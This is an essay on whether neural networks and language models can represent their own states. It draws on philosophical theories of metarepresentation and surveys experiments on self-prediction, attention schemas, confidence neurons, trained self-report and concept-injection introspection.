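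A blog post on Shea's paper, *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), uses a price tag to explain his test for metarepresentation. If I remark that a price tag came from a dot-matrix printer, I describe a representation but not its content. If I say that the price is more than I planned to spend, I describe its content. Shea counts a state as a metarepresentation if the content of another representation figures in the conditions under which the state is correct or satisfied. His argument applies this test to a simple model in which an agent expects a certain reward from each action and gets the reward at once:

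1. The stored expectation is a representation of the reward an action will bring on average.
2. The error signal depends on how that expected amount compares with the reward received.
3. Other processes use the signal to raise or lower the expectation in proportion.
4. The signal therefore has a descriptive content, that the expectation differs from the feedback by a certain amount, and a directive content, that the expectation should change accordingly.
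5. Both contents concern what the expectation represents, so the signal is a metarepresentation.

A selection history would support this reading only if it explained why the signal came to depend on the expectation. One possible reason is that this dependence stops the estimate from growing without limit. If an action always brings a reward of 1, the estimate starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate is about 0.995 after 50 trials. If the signal were the reward alone, the estimate would rise by 0.1 each time and reach 5. An animal that relied on such estimates would favour actions it had tried often over actions that brought larger rewards.

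What the stored number represents helps explain why the arrangement lasted, though a sceptic could object that the subtraction uses only the number, whatever it represents. Subtracting the number helps only because the animal also uses it as a forecast of reward. The same subtraction would be useless if the number recorded the time of day.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor rejects Shea's conclusion in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, arguing that prediction errors are evaluations, not representations, and have their own purpose and standards of success. She draws on Brian Skyrms, who identifies the content of a signal with how much it changes the probabilities of different states of the world. If two states are equally likely and a signal makes their probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, its content is the pair of changes. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that a receiver needs information about how the world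 probably is, not how far the probabilities have moved. Figdor thinks Godfrey-Smith overlooks what such signals are for. A system can use a measure of change to adjust itself, even though the measure doesn't describe the current state of the world.

A defender of Shea can reply that an error signal can be the wrong size. Suppose a reward exactly matches the expectation, but a drug adds 0.4 to the signal that follows. The signal no longer matches the gap between expectation and reward, so the expectation rises even though it was accurate. That looks like a failure to meet a correctness condition. Figdor could call it a bad evaluation instead, and the choice between these descriptions depends on whether an evaluation of a representation has to represent that representation. If Figdor is right, a signal could have the function of responding to the system's own states without representing them.

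Another objection is that metarepresenting requires concepts, such as a concept of oneself, as well as reference to the content of the first-order representation (Proust 2019). On this view, an error signal in a simple animal would not qualify, though the animal might still monitor its own states. Shea's test applies to representations that require no concepts, so Shea and Proust's disagreement about dopamine reflects a more basic one about what metarepresentation is.

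Even if Shea is right that the error signal represents the expectation, the two are different states. An animal's learning process is also part of the animal, whereas in most artificial networks that learn from reward, the training program computes the error outside the network, and the finished network can run without it. Such an error would represent the network's expectation, but it would be the network's own state only if we count the training program as part of the system.

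### A second content from a new consumer

The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed that a single state could represent both the world and itself. In *Explaining the phenomena*, he starts with perceptual states in a short-term memory store, where several downstream systems can use them. One of these is a mind-reading system, which forms thoughts about mental states and distinguishes how things are from how they seem.

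Carruthers combines this with consumer semantics, a family of theories on which a state's content depends partly on what its consumers can do with it. Systems that form beliefs about the world can use a percept of red to judge that something is red. A mind-reading system can use the same percept to judge that something seems red. He argues that once a mind-reading system is in place, the percept has two contents, *red* and *seems red*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes first-order theories on which the percept has only the content *red* and feeds into thoughts about red and actions guided by redness.

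Carruthers cites people who wear lenses that turn the visual field upside down as evidence that consumers can change content. At first they see everything inverted and move clumsily. If they can move around and act, they eventually see things upright again, although the input from the lenses has not changed. On his account, the systems that plan and control action have learned to interpret the same states differently.

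David Robb objects that a percept can't gain an actual property merely by being available to higher-order thought. He adds that when someone thinks "What a vivid experience!", the thought seems to occur because the experience already has that property. Carruthers replies with the example of a belief that it will be windy and cold. Part of what gives this belief its content is a disposition to infer that it will be windy. The belief has that content even if the person never draws the inference, and if they do, the earlier belief explains why. He says the same of a percept and the higher-order thoughts it can cause.

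This reply invites a second objection, that the explanation is as empty as saying opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Carruthers answers that such statements can explain a particular event, such as someone falling asleep because their drink contained a soporific. But they don't explain how soporifics work, and he accepts that his higher-order contents likewise don't explain why people make higher-order judgements at all.

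Carruthers prefers a theory on which a state's content is determined by what the system is disposed to infer from it, so a new consumer could change that content without any history of selection. If engineers connected a reporting component to one layer of a language model, every state the component could report on might immediately gain a second content. A teleosemantic version would also require that the system came to use percepts as information about experience because this use had succeeded.

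A person who sees a white wall under a red lamp could have such a history. They would be wrong to judge that the wall is red, but right to judge that it looks red. A system that switches to the second judgement when it detects odd lighting will make fewer mistakes, so learning could favour it. Because this would change how the percept is used but not when it occurs, this history avoids the argument against selecting for trivial self-information.

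The difficulty is that the second content is true whenever the percept occurs, because if the percept has the content *red*, then something does seem red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers often regard the capacity for misrepresentation as essential to representation. Carruthers could answer that some contents, such as "I am here now", are never false when used but still have a role in inference. That answer fits his inferential theory better than a theory in which functions explain content by explaining error.

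If the account works, it provides strict self-representation, since the state's higher-order content is about that same state. Carruthers later abandoned the account. Closer to Truth's *Carruthers First Order Representationalism* presents him as defending a first-order theory and looking back in 2017 on his earlier reasons for preferring dual content.

### Representing the whole through a part

Kriegel instead proposes that one part of a conscious state represents another part directly, and that the state thereby represents itself as a whole indirectly. Similarly, a photograph of the front of a house is also a photograph of the house. Because the two parts of the state are distinct, one can cause the other.

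The activation that classified titles gives a rough model of this. Its size carries information about how reliable its sign is, and training favoured this arrangement because it lowered the loss. But representing part of something does not usually amount to representing the whole, so to support Kriegel's stronger claim, the training history would also have to explain why the size carries information about the whole activation and not just its sign.

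One objection is that this is a higher-order theory under another name. If one part of a state represents another part, we could call the parts two states and say that one represents the other. Kriegel answers that the parts are integrated, so they form a whole rather than just a collection. A molecule is a whole in this sense, because it ceases to exist when its atoms separate, even though all the atoms remain.

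In a network, we could look for this unity in how consumers use the state. If later components respond only to the activation's overall value, its size and sign affect the output together, and training shapes them together. If one component responds to the size and another to the sign, there is less reason to treat them as a single state. But even strong integration shows only that there is a whole to represent, and one part might still represent only the other. So at the level where error is possible, Kriegel's account describes one part representing another. The whole state represents itself only if representing a part is enough to represent the whole.

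### Signs that stand for their own time and place

Millikan discusses a different kind of reflexive sign, one whose own time and place stand for themselves. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers take cover. The slap signals danger at about the time and place it occurs, so it needs no separate element for "now" or "here".

Selection can explain why the time of a beaver's tail slap stands for that same time, even though the information that a slap occurs when it does is as trivial as any state's information about itself. Beavers could in principle have evolved to take cover an hour after hearing a slap, or to take cover somewhere else. Those that took cover at once survived more often because danger tended to be present when and where the slap occurred. The beavers' responses varied, and the relation between slaps and danger could vary too, so selection favoured one rule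 for using the slap's time over other possible rules.

One could object that the time and place are not elements of the sign. The philosopher John Perry held that when someone says "It is raining", the statement is about a particular place although no part of it stands for that place. Similarly, the circumstances of the beaver's slap would supply the place of the danger without anything representing it. Millikan holds that the place of the slap does represent the place of the danger. In her favour, moving the slap changes where it signals danger, much as changing a word changes what a sentence means.

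Similarly, in a language model, the "unknown" pattern can occur at any name in a text, and its position determines which name it concerns. In a sentence that mentions both Michael Jordan and the misspelled "Michael Joordan", a consumer that applied the pattern to the wrong name would tend to increase the loss. Training can therefore favour consumers that treat the pattern's position as standing for itself.

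The slap's time and place are reflexive, meaning that they stand for themselves, but the slap as a whole is about danger. Similarly, a reflexive element does not make the pattern a representation of itself. Millikan's account explains how a state can be about its own system without a concept of that system. If the "unknown" pattern has the function of informing about failed recall, it need not contain a separate element that means "this network", because the network in which it occurs can stand for itself. The same pattern in two copies of Gemma would therefore concern a different network's recall in each. The claim that recall is failing could still be false, because the pattern could occur when retrieval succeeds.

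## Training objectives that reward accurate self-information

Ordinary next-word prediction rewards a network at most indirectly for carrying information about itself. Some researchers have used objectives that reward this directly, for example by scoring a network on how well it predicts its own activity. If gradient descent ever shapes a state because the state carries information about the network, as the argument's third premise claims, it should do so under these objectives.

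An objective that rewards accurate self-information supports the premise only if the loss falls because some state carries accurate information about the network. To be a good candidate for representation, the state should also be used by a later part of the network. A state that only the training program reads has no consumer inside the network.

### Networks that predict their own activity

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave classifiers an extra task. As well as naming the class of an input, the output layer had to predict the activations of a chosen layer in the same network. The loss was

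L = w₁ · (classification loss) + w₂ · (average of (â − a)²),

where a is an activation in the chosen layer, â is the network's prediction of it, and w₁ and w₂ set the importance of the two tasks.

The networks classified handwritten digits, small photographs of objects, and film reviews. The researchers expected self-prediction to make the networks simpler. To test this, they measured the spread of the weights in the final layer, since a narrow spread means more weights are close to zero. They also measured the real log canonical threshold, which is roughly the number of parameters a trained network effectively uses. They trained each version ten times and compared it with networks that only classified.

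Self-prediction lowered both measures on all three tasks, and the second measure usually fell further when self-prediction was weighted more heavily. Self-prediction slightly improved the classification of film reviews, but not of digits or photographs. The two smallest digit networks failed to learn their main task at the highest self-prediction weightings.

These results show that self-prediction changes a network, but not that the network ends up with accurate information about itself. A commenter on *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a post by the same team about the work, noted that the paper did not report how accurate the self-predictions were. In the digit networks, accurate predictions would also have been easy, because the output layer received the activations it had to predict as input and could copy them. The photograph networks had a harder task because they also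 had to predict the input to the layer before the output layer.

The predictions also had no consumer, meaning that no other part of the network used them. Premakumar and colleagues removed the outputs that made them before measuring complexity, and the remaining network was still a complete classifier. On Shea's account, the predictions might still have the function of matching the activations, because feedback stabilised them as outputs.

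### When the target moves towards its description

When a network is trained to predict its own activations, the same loss also adjusts the weights those activations depend on. Training can therefore reduce the error by moving the activations closer to the prediction, as well as in the usual way, by moving the prediction closer to the activations.

Suppose an activation a is u times x, where x is +1 or −1, and the network predicts it as k times a. The loss is then

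(ka − a)² = (k − 1)²u².

If k starts at 0 and u at 1, the loss is 1. One update with a step size of 0.1 raises k to 0.2 and lowers u to 0.8, which reduces the loss to about 0.41. Either change alone would have reduced it to 0.64. The prediction has improved, but the activation is also smaller and therefore easier to predict. With no other task to keep the activation large, further updates would continue to shrink it.

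Another commenter on *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer* described an extreme version, in which the network always predicts zero and training shrinks the activations until they are close to zero. The predictions would then be very accurate but carry no information about the activations, because a constant does not change the probability of anything. A low self-prediction loss therefore does not prove that the predictions carry self-information, let alone that they have the function of representing the network.

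The team replied that their loss does more than shrink activations. If W is the matrix that produces the predictions, and E is the difference between W and the identity matrix, which copies activations exactly, the gradient on W depends on E and on how the activations vary together. They also found that W never became the identity. But the gradient on W disappears once E has no effect on the activations that occur. If training reduced the variety of those activations, W could predict well while staying far from the identity, so the finding doesn't rule out the commenter's explanation. A better test would compare self-prediction with a direct penalty on large activations, which the team said they would try.

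The distinction matters for function as well as for accuracy. A thermometer matches a room's temperature because the room affects it, while the dial on a thermostat matches because it affects the room. If training lowers the loss by moving activations towards a prediction, the prediction works more like the dial, and its training history gives us less reason to say that its function is to inform about the activations.

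Engineers can prevent this with a stop-gradient, which makes the training program treat a quantity as fixed when computing the gradient. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tests its effect on language models that learn to predict their own next hidden state. Letting the gradient change the target state lowered the prediction losses by about 0.02, but it did not improve how well separate decoders could predict later words from the hidden states. The best results came from stop-gradients on both the target state and the part of the network that turns states into word probabilities. On two puzzle tasks, high accuracy required the stop-gradient on the target. Some of the reduction in loss therefore seems to have come from making the states easier to predict rather than more informative.

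A stop-gradient can also prevent a state from acquiring a function. *Loopholing All the Way* (2026) describes a language model that processes a text in several passes, each of which receives a state from the pass before. By default, a stop-gradient blocks the loss from changing the weights through the earlier passes. The last pass can learn to use the state it receives, but training does not shape the earlier pass to make that state more useful. Without the stop-gradient, the earlier pass learns to produce states that help the later one. So to train a state to carry information about the network, the gradient should flow back to that state from whatever uses it, but not from a description to the thing it describes.

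*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) uses a target that is harder for a system to meet by becoming simpler. The system disables or replaces its own components, records how its performance changes, and fits a model that predicts the effects of changes the system has not tried. When the number of experiments on pairs of components rose from 4 to 56, the average error on untried changes fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. In a control, shuffling which result belonged to which change raised the error from 0.0138 to 0.0740, so the predictions depended on facts about this particular system.

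When the system used the predictions to choose how to reorganise itself, its choices fell short of the best available by about a third less, on average, than random ones. They were not significantly better than choices based on a direct record of earlier results. This counts against the learned model but not against self-information, because a record of what happened when a system altered its own parts is also information about that system. The more serious limitation is that Tomaszewski fitted the model to predict the effects of changes before using it to choose among them, so success in choosing didn't shape the predictions. It would have done so if training had run from the consumer back to the state it used.

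### Agents with a model of their own attention

According to attention schema theory, a system controls its attention better if it has a simplified model of that attention, which suggests a reason for a consumer to need self-information. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, tested this with an agent that had to catch a falling ball. The agent saw a 10-by-10 grid in which each pixel was black or grey at random, except inside a small spotlight that removed the noise. It could move the spotlight and earned points for keeping the ball inside it and for catching the ball. A second grid showed the spotlight's current position and served as the attention schema.

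After 150,000 training games, agents with the second grid scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking the ball and about 0.8 out of 2 for catching it. Their scores dropped sharply when the researchers blanked the second grid. Agents that never had it reached only about 0.4 for tracking. They could still in principle locate the spotlight, which was visible as a clean patch in the noise, but extracting its position this way was much harder.

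This shows that a network can learn to depend on accurate information about its own attention. But the designers supplied that information, so training did not make it accurate. In Dretske's terms, learning recruited an existing indicator. The indicator is part of the agent's input, so whether it belongs to the network depends on where we draw the boundary.

In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024), Piefke, Doerig and colleagues modified the game so that the agent itself had to maintain the schema. The second grid contained a black square that began in the same place as the spotlight but moved separately. At every step the agent chose where to move the spotlight, the paddle and the square. It received no reward for making the square match the spotlight.

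The agent learned to use the square anyway:

| Condition, with half the pixels noisy | Tracking score (maximum 4) | Catching score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent moves the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square always copies the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Trained agent, but the square moves at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Trained agent, with the square removed | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Agent that trained without a square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

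The random-movement test is fairer than removing the square, because the agent had never trained without one. Piefke and colleagues then trained a separate network to work out the spotlight's position from the square. It was right 61 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent when the square moved at random and 1.6 per cent by chance. Accuracy with random squares was still well above chance because they began in the right place and moved down at the same rate. Accuracy was 60 per cent from the agent's view of the game alone and 81 per cent when the square was added. So the square supplied information about the spotlight that the view left out, though it was not a copy of the spotlight.

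This is better evidence for the third premise, because the agent both produced the square's movements and used the square to act. The agent was rewarded for tracking and catching the ball, so it could not raise its reward just by making the spotlight easy to describe. If the spotlight followed a badly placed square, it would lose the ball.

But the square could have been tracking the ball instead of the spotlight. A tracking score of 3.74 means that the ball was in the spotlight on about 97 per cent of steps, so anything that tracked one would nearly always track the other. The same problem arises whenever an internal mode always matches an outside feature. If the square stays with the spotlight when the spotlight loses the ball, and this helps the agent recover the ball, we have good reason to say that the square's function concerns the agent's attention.

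The square mattered most at intermediate noise levels, where the spotlight was hardest to locate from the view alone. When every pixel outside the spotlight was black, its position was obvious, and moving the square at random hardly affected the agent's scores. Yet the square still carried more information about the spotlight than a randomly moving one did. The agent barely used this self-information, at least by the end of training. Tests on the finished agent cannot show whether the information had helped earlier.

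The experiment also made the discovery easier than it would be in an unrestricted network, because the researchers provided a square of the right size in the right starting place, with only three possible moves. The square is part of the agent's input, so the information leaves the network and comes back at the next step, much as a language model's words do.

According to *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, attention schema theory requires a system to attribute the attention it models to itself, not just to model attention in general. The ball game has only one spotlight, so nothing in it would reward a separate sign for "mine". On Millikan's view of reflexive signs, this may not matter, because the agent in which the state occurs can stand for itself. But then success in the game is not evidence that the agent distinguishes its own attention from anyone else's.

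Games with several agents would require that distinction. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) gave cooperating agents a module that learned to predict the output of their own attention. The module could also switch off individual attention scores, so it controlled attention as well as describing it. This design did best in a game about avoiding ghosts and another about cleaning a maze, although the researchers call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal. They also tested several variants, including one without the switching, but none that kept the switching and dropped the prediction loss. The comparison therefore does not show whether predicting their attention correctly helped the agents.

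Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a version of this design to test whether one network could judge another's attention. A "sender" network classified images, and a "receiver" learned to distinguish the sender's real attention patterns from scrambled ones. Either network could have an attention schema or lack one:

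| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% correct | 70.6% correct |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% correct | 52.8% correct |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. A schema in the receiver made it somewhat better at judging attention, but a schema in the sender had a much larger effect, making the sender's attention easier to judge. Neither network classified images better with a schema. When two networks had to colour a picture together without overlapping, pairs with schemas earned an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.76 for pairs without. In mixed pairs, the network without a schema came to colour more than its partner, which the researchers take as a sign that the partner had become easier to predict.

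These results fit the idea that self-prediction changes its target. A network that is easy to predict may be easier for others to cooperate with, and a history of successful cooperation could explain why that trait persists. But the trait would be regularity, not accurate self-information. Part of the difference may also have a simpler explanation. Only the networks with schemas could switch off some of their attention scores, which may have made their patterns easier to distinguish from scrambled ones regardless of any self-prediction.

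In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) build the use of the model into attention even more directly. Their design compresses a network's attention scores into a limited set of codes, reconstructs the scores from the codes, and adds the reconstruction to the original scores. One part of the loss penalises differences between the reconstructed and original scores. They report higher accuracy and faster learning on image classification, and benefits for language tasks.

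The consumer is clear here, but it is less clear that accuracy helps it. If the reconstruction were perfect, adding it would double every score and concentrate attention more sharply on the items with the highest scores, which the network could also achieve with larger weights. Any further benefit at that stage must come from differences between the reconstruction and the original, for instance because the codes leave out noise. The error penalty may also make attention more regular, since the loss as written lets the original scores move towards the reconstruction.

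### Confidence

Language models need no extra module to get feedback on how confident they should be. The ordinary pre-training loss already provides it. Suppose a certain word follows in 70 per cent of cases of some kind, and the network gives it probability q each time. The average loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

This is about 0.693 if q is 0.5, about 0.611 if q is 0.7, and about 0.765 if q is 0.9. The slope is

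−0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q),

which is zero only at q = 0.7. If q is lower, training pushes it up, and if q is higher, training pushes it down. The loss therefore rewards calibration, meaning that things the network predicts with a probability of 0.7 happen about 70 per cent of the time.

A probability of 0.7 might be right for two different reasons. The text might report tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Or it might state the capital of a country, which is a definite fact, but one that the network recalls correctly for 70 per cent of countries. The average loss is the same in both cases. A confidence state could therefore be tracking the coin's bias in the first case and the network's reliability in the second.

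The two cases differ when the network's recall improves. If it gets 95 per cent of the capitals right, the best probability for its answer rises to 0.95, while the best probability for heads stays at 0.7 however good the network is. An accurate estimate of the network's own reliability can therefore lower the loss in the capitals case, but in the coin case an accurate estimate of the bias is enough. Most predictions probably involve both kinds of uncertainty, because a text can be unpredictable and the network can also fail to use the clues in it.

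Ordinary next-word prediction does little to train a network to distinguish gaps in its own recall from chance in the world. If it has to output 0.7 in either case, the same state can serve for both. This would change if the network could look up an answer for a small penalty. Suppose a look-up adds 0.2 to the loss but reveals a country's capital with certainty. With recall at 70 per cent, looking up the capital reduces the total loss from 0.611 to about 0.2. Looking up a coin's bias raises it to 0.811, because the next toss is no more predictable. Training a model to use a search tool could therefore favour a state that tracks the difference.

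Rewards for whole answers can be less helpful. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and a refusal earn 0, guessing is never worse than refusing, so information about reliability can't increase the reward. If a wrong answer instead earns −1, guessing is better than refusing only when the chance of being right is above a half. The network then benefits from information about whether its chance is above a half, but a more precise estimate earns nothing extra. How much post-training rewards accurate self-information therefore depends on details such as the scores for wrong answers and refusals.

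Networks appear to contain parts that use something like confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies "entropy neurons", which affect how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, a sequence of 200 tokens twice in a row. Limiting the activity of the strongest neuron reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70 per cent, a much larger effect than steering hidden states had in *From Simulation to Enaction*. The 2024 paper concludes that such neurons improve performance by calibrating the output.

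The experiment shows that the neuron affects confidence, but not what it carries information about. When a text repeats itself, a network can predict the next token by copying what followed the same token earlier. The neuron might keep confidence down because that copying is unreliable, or because repeated sequences in ordinary text often stop repeating. The first explanation fits a training history concerned with the network, and the second fits one concerned with the text. The paper also reports neurons that lower confidence by moving predictions towards each token's overall frequency. This is a sensible default when the network lacks better evidence, but token frequency is also a fact about text.

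A good test would alter only the network's reliability. Researchers could damage the copying mechanism, continue training on the same text, and see whether the entropy neuron's response changed. If the neuron became more active wherever the damaged mechanism failed, and calibration improved as a result, this would support the claim that the neuron's function concerns the network, whereas the finished neuron's effect on entropy does not.

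### Training on self-report

A more direct approach is to train a model to answer questions about itself. The training targets then depend on the model's own behaviour or states, unlike in ordinary pre-training.

*Looking Inward* (2024) trains models to predict how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. Before this training, most models did worse than a rule that always gives the most common response, and only GPT-4o beat that rule, narrowly. The predictions of GPT-4o and Llama 70B matched their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour, but for most of the models there was no notable difference.

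The paper also uses a comparison with another model to test whether trained self-prediction draws on information that only the model itself has. Model A learns to predict its own behaviour, and model B learns to predict A's behaviour from records of it. If both have learned a general theory of how models like A respond, B should do about as well as A. If A does better, it probably has some information that B lacks. The paper concludes from the results that models can learn about themselves by introspection.

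The comparison is a good control for a theory that anyone could learn from the records, but it is weaker evidence that A has a state about itself. A person asked how they would answer "What is 7 times 8?" can work out the answer and report it without consulting any information about their own arithmetic. A model could likewise predict its response by running most of the computation that would produce it. Model B cannot use this method reliably to predict A's response, because its own response may differ from A's. So the method could give A an advantage over B.

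Such reuse might still involve self-representation. If the question asks for the second letter of the response, the network has to produce a likely response internally and extract the letter from it. A later component then uses an earlier state of the same network, and the loss is low only if that state matches what the model would say. But the component may be using the state only as "56", not as "the answer this network would give". Training would favour distinguishing the two only if it included cases where the correct answer and the model's own answer differ. A model that says "54" when asked for the product should then predict that it will say "54", even if another part of the network could work out that the product is 56.

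*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) asks models to report how they make a choice rather than what they choose. Fine-tuning first taught the models to give particular weights to different attributes when making decisions. The models could then accurately report these weights as numbers. Further training made the reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over to other complex decisions, including ones the models had not been fine-tuned to make.

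Memorised answers cannot explain an improvement on decisions outside the training, but learning a better theory of how models usually decide could. For example, a model might learn that rent usually matters more than daylight in a choice between flats, and report that without using any information about its own decision. The comparison with model B would help here too. If model B can learn to predict the reported importance just as accurately from general facts about decisions, training need not have favoured a special source of information inside the first model.

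Whether training can favour such a source also depends on how much the target varies. Suppose a model always gives rent an importance of 0.8, and training rewards it for reporting this number. A fixed answer of 0.8 is always correct, so no activation has to carry information about the importance of rent. Training on many different decisions helps, because the correct report then varies. Changing how the model decides while continuing to train its reports would help more. Reports based on the current process should follow the change, whereas reports based on a learned theory will be right only about how the model used to decide.

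Researchers could run a similar test after training by fine-tuning the model only on choices, so that the importance of rent in its decisions falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and then asking the model to report that importance. If the answer is still 0.8, the report relies on something out of date. An answer near 0.3 would suggest that the report depends on the new decision process, or on something that changed with it. Researchers would also have to rule out that the model infers 0.3 from its own recent choices, as an observer could.

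Training on self-report can also change the behaviour being reported. Largely the same weights produce both the report and the behaviour, so a model could become easier to predict by giving more uniform responses. If researchers record the behaviour beforehand, the target stays fixed, but the reports may then describe how the model behaved before training rather than how it behaves now. Researchers can guard against both problems by testing the final model's reports against its current behaviour and comparing their accuracy with that of always guessing the most common response.

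The consumer of a self-report is usually a person or a scoring program outside the network. There may also be consumers inside it, since some components have to turn earlier states into words, and those words become input for what the model writes next. For example, a report of low confidence could lead the model to look something up. Training on the success of the whole sequence could then favour accurate reports because the model uses them. Training on the report alone would not favour accuracy for this reason.

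### How the cases compare

In order of how well they meet both conditions, the cases are:

| Objective | Does the loss fall, or the reward rise, because a state is right about the network? | Does the network use the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned attention schema (Piefke and colleagues) | Probably, though the state may track the ball instead | Yes, and performance collapses when the state is scrambled |
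| Confidence in next-word prediction | Partly, where the uncertainty comes from the network's own failures | Yes, in setting the output probabilities |
| Supplied attention schema (Wilterson and Graziano) | Yes, but the designers made it accurate | Yes, through learning |
| Self-experiments (Tomaszewski) | Yes, as the shuffled control indicates | Yes, but only after the model of the system is complete |
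| Trained self-report (*Looking Inward*, Plunkett) | Yes for the report, but a theory or a rerun of the process may suffice | Perhaps, on the way to the report |
| Prediction of attention (Liu, Farrell, Saxena and their colleagues) | Unclear, because the attention can change to suit the description | Yes by design, with small or uncertain benefits from accuracy |
| Prediction of activations (Premakumar and colleagues) | Partly, but the activations can become easier to predict | No |

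This ranking gives more weight to a trained link between a state and its consumer than to an explicit question about the self, because the third premise concerns why training shaped a state. In the ball game, scrambling the square shows that the agent depends on it, and the reward for tracking explains why training would favour that dependence. A correct self-report does not show which state produced it. Someone who cares mainly about accuracy would still rank self-report higher, since its target is explicitly the model's own behaviour.

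Confidence comes second because it is the only case in the table that arises in ordinary pre-training, without a task or module designed for self-modelling. The evidence for it also has the larger gap. The arithmetic proves that a network can lower its loss by responding to its own reliability, but the experiments on entropy neurons do not show that those neurons developed for this reason.

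## Self-information that no training objective asked for

A network can carry information about itself without any of these objectives. Some of that information is present before training starts, because the parts of a network compute their activations from one another.

### Traces of earlier computation

If a layer doubled the values it received from the previous layer, an observer could recover those values exactly by halving the layer's activations. Random weights mix the values and lose some of them, but the layer's activations usually still depend on the earlier ones to some degree, and any such dependence counts as information.

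Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, preserve clearer traces. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and the addition stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Suppose the total in an untrained network has 4,096 dimensions, and 64 layers each add a vector of length 1 in a random direction. An observer can check whether a particular layer made its addition by measuring the total along that layer's direction. The result will be about 1 if it did and about 0 if it didn't. The other 63 vectors add noise with a standard deviation of √63/64, or about 0.12, so the observer will almost never confuse the two.

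A transformer also stores some of its activations for each token, and attention heads working on later tokens can retrieve them. Recurrent networks instead carry a state from one step to the next. If the rule is

new h = 0.9h + x,

where h is the state and x is a fresh random input, the correlation between the state and its own value ten steps earlier is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The 0.9 could be a randomly chosen starting weight.

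### Carrying information and using it

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four features that people may have in mind when they call an internal state a representation. The state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that later parts of the system could easily use, and those parts may actually use it. A rat looking for food in a maze might have a state that carries detailed information about the walls' texture, which doesn't help it find food. The signals leaving the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them much further before that information is easy to read.

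The network could use the traces in its residual stream, since a single measurement along the right direction recovers them. This does not mean that the network uses them or that they are useful to it.

Researchers usually look for information in a network with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) showed early on how little a successful probe can prove. It used probes to predict words' grammatical tags from the hidden states of several networks. When the probes had all the available labelled data, the best of the trained networks beat untrained ones, whose weights were still random, by only a few percentage points. The paper suggests that with so much data a probe can memorise which tags go with which configurations of words.

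One check is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels, for example by giving each word a random tag. If the probe learns these about as well as the real labels, its success on the real ones is mostly evidence of what the probe can learn rather than of what the network represents.

Another problem with probing for self-information is that the input alone may be enough to predict the network's state. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments that asked models to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. In one, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, a prompt contradicted something the model knew, for instance by giving Rome as the capital of France. The labels graded the model's internal preference for the stored answer, Paris, on a three-level scale. After seeing some labelled examples, Llama 3 70B predicted the grade correctly 46 per cent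 of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48 per cent. Singh and colleagues then trained probes only on the embeddings of "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. These probes were correct 50 per cent of the time for Llama and 57 per cent for Gemma. So the models could have predicted facts about their own states without using those states as evidence.

Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out whether it uses some information. They can delete the information from the activations and see whether performance drops more than it does when they delete random directions, since any deletion can do some damage. Information that fails this test can still be perfectly readable, like the internal mode in the coin-toss example after training had reduced its influence on the output to almost nothing.

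A successful deletion test is still not enough to establish an etiological function, because a network may use information in a situation that never arose in training. Some language models appear to do this when researchers tamper with their activations.

### Reporting an inserted concept

It is fairly easy for an outside observer to detect such tampering. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), linear probes on a model's activations detected interventions with accuracies of 95.8 and 75.0 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked whether the model itself can report an intervention. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and ran the main experiment as follows:

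1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference is a vector v for the concept of bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials.
3. On injection trials, add the vector to the residual stream at one layer, so that new h = h + αv, where α sets the strength.
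4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. Have a second model grade the answer. A success has to be coherent, claim detection and name the concept, and the claim has to come before the name.

The order in the last step matters because the vector also makes the model more likely to talk about bread. If the model had already mentioned bread for no reason, it could infer the injection from its own words.

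Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded on about 20 per cent of injection trials at the best layer and strength. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In 100 trials without an injection, no production model claimed to detect one. When Lindsey injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer is no, Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often.

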